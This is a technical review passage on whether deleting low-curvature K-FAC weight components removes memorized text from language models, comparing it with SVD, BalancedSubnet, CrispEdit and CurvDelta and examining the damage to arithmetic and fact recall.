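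The dilution argument explains why the edit could affect passages that nobody has identified. A direction that only one passage uses will look flat in a sample of 20 million tokens, whether or not the passage is in the sample. The researchers therefore only need to measure which directions most other text uses, and don't have to find the memorized text. The next section covers how well this works in practice.

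### How accurate is K-FAC?

Besides assuming that inputs and gradients are independent, K-FAC approximates each weight matrix separately and ignores interactions between layers by setting the Fisher entries that link different matrices to zero. Consider a model with output w₂w₁x, where both weights are 1 and x² averages 1. Raising w₁ by a small amount d and lowering w₂ by d leaves the output almost unchanged, so the true curvature in this direction is zero, but K-FAC estimates a loss increase of d². If both weights fall by d, the true increase is about 2d², but K-FAC again estimates d².

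K-FAC therefore can't detect the flat directions between layers that the earlier work on degeneracy emphasized. It could also misjudge the combined effect of editing several layers at once, which Merullo and colleagues do. Some theory supports ignoring these interactions. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that the terms linking different blocks of weights become relatively small as the number of possible outputs grows, and a language model has many possible next tokens. But the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, before any training.

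Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) show in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* that certain interactions between activations weaken with distance in the network if the connections between layers are weak enough. They caution that this result doesn't bound the size of the terms K-FAC discards. Even if it did, the discarded terms between layers 23, 24 and 25 could still be large because these layers are adjacent.

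Hong and colleagues measured how much each simplification contributes to the total error. They trained small networks on 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits so that they could compute the exact Hessian. They then replaced the Hessian with successively cruder approximations, inverted each one, and checked how well the inverse undid the true Hessian.

| Simplification | Share of the total error |
|---|---|
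| Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix | 0–9% |
| Ignoring interactions between layers | 7–22% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvectors within each layer | 9–51% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues within each layer | 35–70% |

The ranges cover networks of different depths, widths and training times. The share of error from ignored interactions rose from 7% to 13% as the depth increased from one to eight. The eigenvalues were the largest source of error in most of the networks. These shares may not apply to the edit because it never inverts the curvature. Inversion gives the most weight to the flattest directions, where small absolute errors matter most. The networks were also tiny and had no attention layers.

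EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-Corrected K-FAC) corrects the eigenvalues. It keeps the components uᵢvⱼᵀ but replaces λᵢμⱼ with the average it was meant to approximate, E[(uᵢ·g)²(vⱼ·a)²], which takes another pass through the data. For the rare token above, EK-FAC would correct the average curvature from 0.0000000001 to 0.0001. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that EK-FAC is provably at least as accurate as K-FAC when error is measured as the sum of squared differences between matrix entries. But EK-FAC uses the same components as K-FAC, so it can't correct any that point in the wrong directions. Hong and colleagues found that K-FAC's eigenvectors matched the true ones less well in deeper networks.

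Researchers disagree about how much the correction helps. Most tests involve influence functions, which use the inverse curvature to estimate how a model's predictions would change if a particular training example were removed. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports that EK-FAC gives better estimates than K-FAC, and Hong and colleagues found the same in their small networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw no clear improvement in language models similar to GPT-2, although they had compressed the gradients first. None of these tests involved removing components. The effect of the correction on such edits is worth testing directly, because the calculation with 10,000 memorized tokens suggests that it could make the edit less selective.

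K-FAC's errors also vary across a network. Wang and colleagues studied individual attention heads in LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images. They compared each head's total curvature under K-FAC with its total under the empirical Fisher, which uses the labels in the data. The two totals nearly agreed for some heads, but the empirical total was almost three times as large for others. The researchers concluded that K-FAC's scores aren't reliable for ranking components across different layers or heads. The edit largely avoids this problem because it ranks components only within a single matrix and keeps a fraction of that matrix's mass. The edit doesn't change if K-FAC underestimates every component in a matrix by the same factor, but errors that vary within the matrix would still change the order.

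The most direct evidence that K-FAC can find flat directions in a large model comes from *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same components for the opposite purpose, to teach a model new facts without damaging its other abilities. At each training step, it writes the gradient in the curvature basis, sets the high-curvature coefficients to zero, and transforms the result back, so the weights move only in flat directions.

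Ikram and colleagues first tested this on a small network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits and then had to learn to recognize clothing. Restricting the updates with K-FAC or EK-FAC gave a balance between accuracy on digits and accuracy on clothing that was reasonably close to the balance from the full Gauss-Newton matrix. They then taught 3,000 facts to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 73.5 to 50.0. With updates restricted to flat directions, the score was 76.0. The method preserved the model's abilities well even when they estimated the curvature from only 100 text samples.

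This shows that K-FAC separates steep directions from flat ones well enough for practical use, and that a model can store new facts in the flat ones. It doesn't show that the model also stores facts from its original training there. The evidence also comes from adding changes along flat directions, while Merullo and colleagues delete what is already there, which can change the weights much more.

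K-FAC is least reliable at the very bottom of the spectrum, where memorization is supposed to be. Merullo and colleagues warn that their estimates of the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable. They say this doesn't affect the edit, which is plausible because the edit removes every component below the cutoff, regardless of order. But the instability could affect attempts to interpret components one at a time. When several eigenvalues are nearly equal, small errors can rotate their eigenvectors into very different directions. Removing all of them has the same effect however they rotate, but the exact direction of a single flat component may be due to noise, which makes it a poor candidate for a mechanism.

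## Does removing low-curvature directions remove memorization?

Removing low-curvature components stops a language model from reciting most of the passages it has memorized, although further training may bring them back. Merullo and colleagues reduced exact recitation of training passages from almost 100% to about 3%. But a simpler edit that ignores curvature worked about as well in the larger of their two language models, so this result alone doesn't show that curvature separates memorization from other computation. Their image experiments and later tests by an independent group give better evidence that it does, at least in some layers.

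### How memorized text activates the components

Before editing any weights, Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly memorized text and ordinary ("clean") text activate different parts of the curvature spectrum. For a component C and layer inputs x, they calculated the ratio

‖Cx_mem‖ / ‖Cx_clean‖.

For a curvature component uᵢvⱼᵀ, this ratio depends only on the input eigenvector vⱼ, and curvature only determines how the eigenvectors are ranked.

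In layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, memorized text produced 23.1% stronger activations than clean text along the bottom half of the eigenvectors, while clean text produced 26% stronger activations along the top tenth. The bands in between followed the same order.

The researchers repeated the comparison with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a weight matrix into perpendicular rank-one parts and ranks them by how much they amplify their inputs. SVD uses only the weights, not data or gradients. Some of the SVD parts also responded differently to the two kinds of text, mainly in the last layer and in one projection near layer 20, but the differences didn't follow the ranking.

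The K-FAC pattern partly follows from how the eigenvectors are defined. The top input eigenvectors are directions along which typical text has large activations, so any unusual text is likely to have smaller activations along them. Many of the memorized passages are unusual text, such as lists of HTML tags and website boilerplate. A fairer comparison would be between these passages and clean text of the same kinds.

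The vision transformer experiments avoid this problem. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorizing. The mislabeled images are otherwise ordinary photographs, so they shouldn't differ from the clean ones in style or subject. In the last layer, the top tenth of the eigenvectors still responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to mislabeled ones, while SVD showed no such pattern. The separation tended to grow with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

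### Recitation after the edit

To test the edit described in the previous section, Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 memorized passages from Dolma, a training corpus for the OLMo-2 models. Each passage has a 64-token prefix and a 48-token suffix, and counts as memorized if the model's top prediction is correct at every suffix position. They removed near-duplicates, then used half of the passages to tune the methods and half to test them. They also tested 512 historical quotations, prompting the model with all but the last eight tokens of each. Goodfire says both methods were trained on the Dolma test passages, which conflicts with the paper. This uncertainty doesn't affect the quotations, because the researchers didn't use them for tuning.

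The table compares the edit with two other methods. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, learns which individual MLP weights to switch off to raise the loss on known memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. The other method removes the parts of a matrix with the smallest singular values. The table gives the share of passages that each model recited exactly and its perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

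| Model and edit | Dolma passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

K-FAC's most impressive result is on the quotations. BalancedSubnet suppressed passages like those it was trained on but left most of the quotations intact, while K-FAC suppressed both. This fits the idea that different memorized passages occupy the same region of the curvature spectrum.

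The edits also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. K-FAC raised perplexity less than BalancedSubnet did in the 7B model (20% against 24%) but more in the 1B model (14% against 10%). BalancedSubnet changed the 7B model's ten most likely next tokens on ordinary text less than K-FAC did, with a similarity score of 0.97 against 0.91. But when prompted with memorized text, models edited with BalancedSubnet often produced nonsense, such as the word "measure" over and over, while models edited with K-FAC usually produced a coherent alternative.

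Every edited model could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the 7B model edited with K-FAC still placed the Dursleys on Privet Drive but moved the street to London, while the edited 1B model moved the family to the village of Barnsley. The preamble may have survived because it appears in so many documents that the directions it uses aren't rare. If so, the edit removes rarely used text rather than memorized text in general.

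Merullo and colleagues also ran a stress test from earlier research, which changes the position of the prompt to see whether suppressed text comes back. The average length of the exact match roughly doubled for all three methods, rising from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens for K-FAC, from 4.6 to 9.8 for BalancedSubnet, and from 6.3 to 12.8 for SVD. The researchers consider this fairly robust because two older methods had gained 13 and 16 tokens. But those methods started at 23 and 19 tokens, so their matches grew by only 57% and 84%. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memories and expect memorized text to resurface after further training or other changes to the model.

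### Does curvature explain the result?

SVD is the most serious challenge to the curvature explanation. In the 7B model, it left two fewer of the 500 Dolma passages memorized than K-FAC did, and about seven more of the 512 quotations. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and perplexity was slightly lower with SVD. In the 1B model, K-FAC did clearly better on the quotations, by 12 percentage points across roughly 650 of them.

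The two edits weren't applied in the same places. The best SVD setting for the 7B model changed only layer 21, where it removed half of the gate projection's singular values and 0.5% of those in the up and down projections. The comparison therefore shows how well each method works after tuning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using curvature in a particular matrix.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the methods may remove similar directions. If a weight matrix amplifies the input directions that are strongest in typical text, its smallest singular values will belong to directions that also have low curvature. They didn't measure this alignment directly. Alternatively, many kinds of damage may disrupt exact recitation. If an edit changed the model's top prediction on 7% of tokens, independently at each position, the chance of reciting all 48 tokens would be 0.93⁴⁸, or about 3%, which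 is close to the Dolma results.

This simple model doesn't explain the quotations, since it predicts 56% (0.93⁸) and K-FAC left only 16%. It is still a reason to compare the edit with random changes that raise perplexity by the same amount. Merullo and colleagues compared K-FAC's effect on recitation only with the effects of BalancedSubnet and SVD, which they had tuned to suppress recitation.

They also tuned the K-FAC edit on known memorized passages. If low curvature were enough to identify memorization, they could have chosen which layers to edit without knowing which passages were memorized. They hope a better understanding of the method will make this possible.

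### Random labels in image classifiers

The image experiments make it easier to tell targeted removal from general damage, because the images with random labels also have correct labels. Merullo and colleagues edited the first and last layers of a vision transformer. For comparison, they kept only 5% of the SVD in the same layers.

| Edit | Random labels reproduced | True labels recovered | Validation accuracy |
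|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

General damage could explain why the network stopped reproducing the random labels, but not why it became more accurate on new images. The network also gave the true label for two-thirds of the images whose random labels it had memorized, so it must have been able to recognize many of them all along, but the memorized labels overrode the correct answers. Its validation accuracy was still below the 77.2% reached by a network trained without random labels.

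SVD suppressed the random labels as well as curvature did, but it recovered fewer true labels and barely improved validation accuracy, so curvature was better for choosing which directions to keep. This is the paper's strongest evidence that curvature separates memorization from shared computation, although memorizing random labels is simpler than memorizing long passages of text.

### Independent tests with exact curvature

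As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the language-model edit. The reproduction project *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* lists only the results expected from the original paper. The closest independent test is *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026), which studied small image classifiers and transformers.

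Bernstein and colleagues calculated the exact Fisher matrix for each layer instead of using K-FAC. As discussed in the previous section, K-FAC may suppress memorization partly because its approximation underestimates the curvature of rare directions. That explanation can't apply to an exact calculation. They then projected a layer's weights onto the k eigenvectors with the highest curvature and discarded the rest.

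One experiment used ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. Keeping about 45 eigenvectors in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on the photographs but reduced accuracy on the noise images from 100% to less than 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on the photographs and noise images rose together as more eigenvectors were kept, so no cutoff separated them. Low curvature therefore distinguishes memorization in some layers but not in others, even without K-FAC's errors.

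Another experiment used CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed. The first layer still responded differently to correctly and incorrectly labeled images, although the projection didn't remove all the memorization. In a later layer, the separation was clear with a Fisher matrix computed from correctly labeled images only, but weaker when the sample included mislabeled ones. With all the layers edited together, only the matrix from correctly labeled images separated the two groups. A large share of memorized examples in the sample can therefore hide the difference. This may be less of a problem for language models, where each passage makes up a tiny part of the sample.

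### Do memorized examples have their own directions?

The argument for the edit assumes that the loss on each memorized example curves sharply in a direction specific to that example. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, found that the loss's curvature with respect to the input, averaged over training, is a good measure of how much a network has memorized an image. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* reports that when an image generator begins to memorize, the training images it copies have higher curvature than those it doesn't.

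Bernstein and colleagues tested the corresponding idea in weight space. They computed the Fisher matrix for a single image and removed its top eigenvectors from the network's weights. The network then misclassified the image more often if it was memorized noise than if it was an ordinary photograph. Removal also changed the network's prediction more often for mislabeled images than for correctly labeled ones, and the network predicted the mislabeled images' true label more often than it kept the false one.

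However, the noise images shared directions with each other. Removing nine eigenvectors for one noise image lowered average accuracy on the whole noise set from 100% to 75.6%. For mislabeled photographs, the same procedure left average accuracy on the others at 99.8%. The idea that memorized examples have separate directions therefore fits the mislabeled photographs better than the noise images.

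The researchers also measured how much each image contributes to the curvature along each eigenvector uₖ of the population Fisher, which is uₖᵀFᵢuₖ for an image with Fisher matrix Fᵢ. In the first layer, photographs contributed most at the top of the spectrum and noise images most at the bottom, as expected. But mislabeled and correctly labeled photographs contributed in the same proportions throughout the spectrum. One likely reason is that the Fisher matrix of a mislabeled photograph also reflects the network's ordinary visual processing of it. The curvature in flat directions therefore doesn't come mainly from mislabeled images, even though removing these directions suppresses the memorized labels.

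### Memorized tasks and a linear model

Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new input. When training used only a few rules, the models first learned to handle unseen rules, then got worse at them as they memorized the training rules. Keeping only the high-curvature directions of an MLP layer reduced performance on memorized rules and improved it on unseen ones, closing about half of the gap to the models' best performance earlier in training. The same edit to an attention layer in the same block only made performance worse.

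The paper explains why such an edit can help using a linear model. Each example has r informative features and d random ones, which Bernstein and colleagues call its barcode. The barcode says nothing about the right answer, but the model can use it to memorize errors in the training labels. If σ² is the total variance of those errors and n is the number of training examples, deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

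ΔR = σ²d / (n − r − d − 1).

The formula applies when n − r is greater than d + 1. With 1,000 examples and 10 informative features, the edit reduces test error by about 1.02σ² if there are 500 barcode features, but by only about 0.05σ² if there are 50. The edit helps more with more barcode features because they give the model more room to memorize errors.

In practice, an edit has to identify the barcode by its low curvature, and the curvature along a feature in this model is the feature's variance. Each barcode feature has a variance of 1, but chance correlations in the sample mix the barcode with any informative feature whose variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or about 1.71 in the first example. Removing flat directions then also removes useful information. The model therefore does best with no edit when label errors are rare, but removing some of the flat directions gives the lowest error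 when they are common enough.

Bernstein and colleagues caution that the pattern across layers may change in larger models, and note that they ignored interactions between layers. They were also surprised that the method works, because the Fisher matrix describes small changes to the weights, while deleting eigenvectors can change them a lot. They suggest that moving far along many flat directions may still change the network's function only slightly, but leave this for future work.

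### Writing new content into flat directions

If flat directions can hold rare content, we should also be able to put new content there. CrispEdit (Ikram and colleagues) did this with new facts, as the previous section described. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to learning new skills and to unlearning (training a model to forget chosen material).

CurvDelta estimates K-FAC on data for which the model's behavior should stay the same. For each weight matrix, it finds the leading eigenvectors of A and G and removes them from every update:

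ΔW = P_out δ P_in.

Here δ is the training update before projection, and P_out and P_in remove its components along the leading output and input eigenvectors. The projected update can therefore include a component uᵢvⱼᵀ only if neither uᵢ nor vⱼ is a leading eigenvector. CrispEdit selects components by the product of the two eigenvalues instead, so it can also include a leading eigenvector paired with one whose eigenvalue is very small.

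Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to forget 10% of a set of invented author profiles. The average probability it gave to the forgotten answers fell from 99.2% to 6.5%, while its score for general usefulness stayed near 63. Ordinary fine-tuning left the probability at 14.4% and lowered the usefulness score to 38.9. In a test on real books, Llama-2-7B's score for reciting forgotten passages fell from 99.7 to 11.6, below the 14.2 of a model trained without them. But its score for knowledge it should have kept also fell, from 69.1 to 55.8, while the model trained without the passages scored 68.6.

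Xiao and colleagues also restricted updates to the same number of high-curvature or random directions. Both alternatives produced less forgetting and made the model less useful at the highest learning rate. This comparison shows that low-curvature directions are better than random ones for changing selected behavior. The recitation experiments lack this kind of control.

It doesn't show that the original model stored the forgotten content in those directions, because training can suppress an answer by adding something that overrides it, without removing what produced it. The method also defines flat directions using the data it is meant to protect, so directions that matter only for the unwanted content count as flat, however often that content appeared in training.

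Flat directions can also hold more than rare facts. When Xiao and colleagues used CurvDelta to teach Llama-2-7B to write code, its average score on two coding tests rose from 15.9 to 40.5, slightly above the 38.5 from ordinary fine-tuning. Its general knowledge score fell by only 1.2 points, compared with 5.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. Coding is a broad skill rather than a set of memorized passages. Flat directions are alike in that the model rarely uses them on the protected data, and it can apparently learn many kinds of content there.

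The experiments also give some evidence about how well local curvature predicts the effects of large updates. Removing more of the leading eigenvectors reduced the change in the model's outputs on protected data, as the K-FAC formula predicts, but the change was larger than the formula's estimate.

### Finding a memory without looking for flatness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, take another approach to locating what a network has learned. They borrow the word "engram" from neuroscience, where it means the physical trace of a memory, and use it for the part of a network's weights responsible for a chosen concept. Their method needs examples of the concept and examples of everything else. For each weight matrix W, they calculate

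W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†.

Σ⁺ is the sum of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x for examples of the concept, and Σ⁻ is the same sum for the other examples. † denotes a pseudoinverse, which is like an inverse but ignores directions in which the inputs have no component. If both matrices have the same eigenvectors, the formula scales the weights along each eigenvector by the fraction of squared activity that comes from the concept. For instance, if the concept contributes 9 units of squared activity along an eigenvector and everything else contributes 1, the formula multiplies the weights along it by 0.9.

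Subtracting W⁺ from W should then remove the concept. When Kwon and colleagues tried this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, subtracting one category's engram reduced accuracy on that category and largely preserved accuracy on the others. If the categories cover all the data, their engrams add up to the original weights, except in directions that don't occur in the data.

The paper connects the formula to Fisher curvature, but the method doesn't select for flat directions. In the two-weight model from the first section, the engram is exactly w₂ for inputs with x₂ = 1 and exactly w₁ for inputs with x₁ = 1, even though the population curvature is fifty times higher along w₁ than along w₂. The CIFAR-10 categories aren't rare either, since each makes up a tenth of the training images. A network can therefore hold removable content in directions it uses often. To find such content, Kwon and colleagues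 need labeled examples of what they want to remove. The curvature edit needs such examples only to choose its settings.

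## Which abilities besides memorization depend on low-curvature directions?

The edit that stops a language model from reciting memorized passages also damages its arithmetic and its recall of facts. It does much less harm to performance on tasks that depend on information in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues ran standard tests on the edited OLMo-2 7B. Its scores were 95–106% of the original model's on logical reasoning, 93–99% on open-book questions, 74–86% on closed-book questions, and 66–74% on mathematics. On memorized text, its scores were only 3–16% of the original model's.

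### Scores on individual tasks

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. BalancedSubnet is the comparison method from the previous section. MMLU-Pro is a set of exam questions in 14 subject areas.

| Task | Original | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (true or false) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA without the page | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
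| PopQA (factual questions) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| MMLU-Pro computer science | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |

BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit, but it lowered the multistep arithmetic score by only 2 points, compared with 17.6 for K-FAC. A general loss of quality therefore doesn't explain the damage to arithmetic. Both edits hurt object counting, so that loss is less specific to low curvature.

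On MMLU-Pro, scores fell most in subjects that involve calculation. Mathematics lost 32% of its original score, chemistry 26%, business 22% and physics 16%, while law lost 7% and history 5%. Engineering also lost only 5%, but the original model had answered just 15% of those questions correctly.

On one GSM8K problem, the edited model made a mistake only in the final addition. The problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same solution as the original, including the correct products 80 and 160, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Goodfire infers from this and similar examples that the lower math scores come largely from arithmetic errors. The edited model's much lower score on SimpleMath, a set of two-digit additions and subtractions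 with no story to interpret, supports this inference.

The evidence that logical reasoning survives is weaker than it looks when results are given as a percentage of the original score, because the scores include lucky guesses. In one yes-or-no task, the model judges whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point. Its score fell from 70.8% to 62.4%, so it kept 88% of its score but lost 40% of its advantage over guessing. That task also involves adding up steps. On another two-answer task, judging whether an argument is valid, the original model scored only 54%. That is 4 points better than guessing, so it had little ability to lose.

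The edited model answers 12 more of the 250 Boolean expressions correctly than the original, which could be chance. Merullo and colleagues illustrate the gain with the expression "False or not (True) and False", which is false. Both models wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The original then joins this to the last term with "or" and gets true, while the edited model joins it with "and" and gets false. But "and" takes priority over "or", so the edited model has also grouped the terms wrongly and reaches the right answer despite two mistakes.

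### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

TriviaQA can be run closed-book, where the model has to retrieve the answer from its weights, or open-book, where the prompt includes a Wikipedia page that contains the answer. The K-FAC edit lowered the model's score by 13.2 points without the page and 4.0 points with it. BalancedSubnet lowered the score more with the page (5.2 points) than without it (1.4 points). The K-FAC edit therefore seems to affect access to stored facts more than the ability to understand a question or find an answer in a text.

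Some stored knowledge survived the edit. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, barely changed even without the relevant fact in the prompt (80.4% to 80.0%). It fell more on TriviaQA and PopQA, which require the model to produce an answer, so the edit may harm recall more than recognition. Alternatively, OpenBookQA may test more common facts. The question format can't fully explain the difference, because accuracy also fell on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, which are multiple choice.

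Merullo and colleagues looked at the effect of frequency across 26 types of factual relation. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by only a few points. Accuracy on the relation between a company and its CEO fell by 78% of its original value. They ordered the relations by how readily an earlier model, OLMo-1, had learned a simple linear structure for them, rather than by counting how often each appears in OLMo-2's training data, so the order only roughly tracks frequency.

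The original model may also have had the lowest confidence on rare facts, in which case almost any damage would change those answers first. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare common and rare facts that the original model gave with equal confidence.

### Activation along the flat directions

The two tasks that lost more from the edit, SimpleMath and TriviaQA, also relied more on the directions it removes. Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly four tasks activate the top tenth and the bottom half of the curvature spectrum in the three edited layers, and compared them with memorized and clean text. Memorized text activated the bottom half about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA did. SimpleMath's activation relative to clean text was higher in the bottom half than in the top tenth. TriviaQA resembled SimpleMath, and Boolean expressions resembled OpenBookQA.

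Four tasks are too few to show how well this measure predicts losses in general. A weakness of the measure, described in the previous section, is that unusual text tends to activate the top eigenvectors less strongly. A list of short sums is unusual text, so SimpleMath might show this pattern regardless of how the model processes the numbers. But Boolean expressions are also unusual, and they looked more like clean text, which is some evidence against this explanation.

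### How language models add

Whether the edit removes memorized arithmetic depends partly on how models do arithmetic. Researchers have studied this in several models, though not in OLMo-2.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic with neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. They studied four models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters. To find which neurons matter, they replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer in the middle and late layers were enough to solve most of the problems.

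Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but together they favor 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems.

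*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes addition as a single algorithm, based on three models, including two of the same ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle with period T, the number a is at the angle 2πa/T, so a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, for example, adding the angles for 6 and 8 gives the angle for 4, the last digit of 14. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the MLPs in layers 14–18 build the representation of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles.

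These two accounts may describe some of the same neurons. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers implements a simple rule, and it also responds to a number's position on a circle with period 2.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers transferred the internal representation of 6 + 8 into another question about months, the model tended to answer "February". They traced the additions in all these tasks to the same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. These neurons fall into clusters that each handle one period.

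Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answers by moving its activations around the circles, but only if they made the circles ten times larger than normal. For this reason, Goodfire's summary of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the evidence compelling but incomplete.

The curvature edit changed layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2's 32. If OLMo-2 is organized like the other models, it has already computed the sum by layer 23, and the edit disrupts how it turns the sum into an answer. A model can compute the correct sum and still answer incorrectly. When Llama answered a question about months incorrectly, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum from its activations in 63% of their tests. The damage to OLMo-2's arithmetic therefore doesn't show that addition itself relies on low-curvature directions.

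### Recall, precise computation and rarity

Models may do arithmetic partly by recall. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model with 7 billion parameters may have memorized some of the problems, and Goodfire compares this to people's use of multiplication tables. The studies of addition found that the same few neurons serve many problems, which is evidence against models storing each sum separately. But models could still have memorized many small rules.

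Arithmetic could also depend on a real algorithm that needs precise directions that the model uses for little else. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that uncommon directions might hold "precise and sophisticated structure" rather than memorized content. The 28 neurons in Llama are a good candidate for such structure.

The sheep problem is consistent with both accounts. The numbers 260 and 220 have the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the edited model could have made its mistake by losing information from the circle with period 100. It could also have lost a heuristic that favors answers near 260.

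Curvature can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't measure what kind of computation a direction supports. Changing a neuron that matters only for addition affects the loss only on text that involves addition, so its average curvature is low whether it stores a memorized sum, a rule for a range of results, or part of an exact algorithm. On this view, low curvature marks whatever is rare in the sample used to estimate curvature. Goodfire accepts a version of this, describing low curvature as a sign of "memorized content and other rarely-used patterns".

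The results for common and rare relations fit the rarity explanation, as does the fact that other methods choose flat directions based on the data they are meant to protect. For example, when new facts are added in several rounds, Ikram and colleagues update their choice of flat directions between rounds to try to protect both the earlier facts and the model's original abilities.

The reasoning results are harder to explain by rarity. The tests include Boar Etruscan, an invented language similar to pig Latin, whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt. Text in this language must be extremely rare in the sample. The operations the model needs, such as copying and moving letters, may be common even if the text isn't. But unless researchers measure how often a model uses an operation, they could explain any result by calling operations common if they survive and rare if they fail.

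An ability's complexity may matter as well as its frequency. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on an artificial mixture of tasks. The smaller models used their neurons for tasks that were either common or simple. The study didn't measure curvature, but its results suggest that a model may treat two equally rare abilities differently if one is more complex.

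Confidence is another possible factor. Because confident predictions have little Fisher curvature, arithmetic could look flat even if sums are common in the sample.

Removing flat components from OLMo-2 cut its GSM8K score by a third, but Ikram and colleagues added facts to another model along flat directions without lowering its score. The results may differ because deletions can change the weights much more than such additions do. The sample used to compute OLMo-2's curvature may also have included little arithmetic.

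### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test the rarity explanation by changing the sample. They could add half of the 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99 to the text used for the K-FAC statistics, keeping pairs such as 27 + 45 and 45 + 27 in the same half, and then test the edited model on the other half. If the model could still do the sums left out of the sample, their directions must have looked flat because arithmetic was rare in the original sample, and different sums must share directions. If it could do only the sums in the sample, it would more likely be recalling them one at a time.

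This experiment wouldn't distinguish an exact algorithm from a bag of heuristics, since different sums share neurons in both, but the pattern of errors might. Damage to one of the exact algorithm's circles should produce errors of particular sizes for all kinds of numbers, while losing a heuristic should affect only the problems it applies to. Merullo and colleagues don't report errors broken down this way.

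Removing random components would show how much arithmetic suffers from deletion in general. For a fair comparison, the random edit should remove the same squared length of weights as the K-FAC edit or raise perplexity by the same amount. BalancedSubnet is only a partial substitute, because it is trained to protect ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues give benchmark scores only for K-FAC and BalancedSubnet. Scores for the SVD edit would also help, since it suppressed recitation about as well as K-FAC in the 7B model without using curvature. Xiao and colleagues compared low-curvature directions with random ones, but for weight updates rather than deletions.

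Merullo and colleagues tried the edit on other layers when choosing their settings, but reported benchmark scores only for the final settings. Editing only the layers where a model computes sums, and separately only the layers where it turns those sums into answers, would show which step depends on flat directions. Researchers could also check whether the edited model's activations still contain the correct sum when its answer is wrong.

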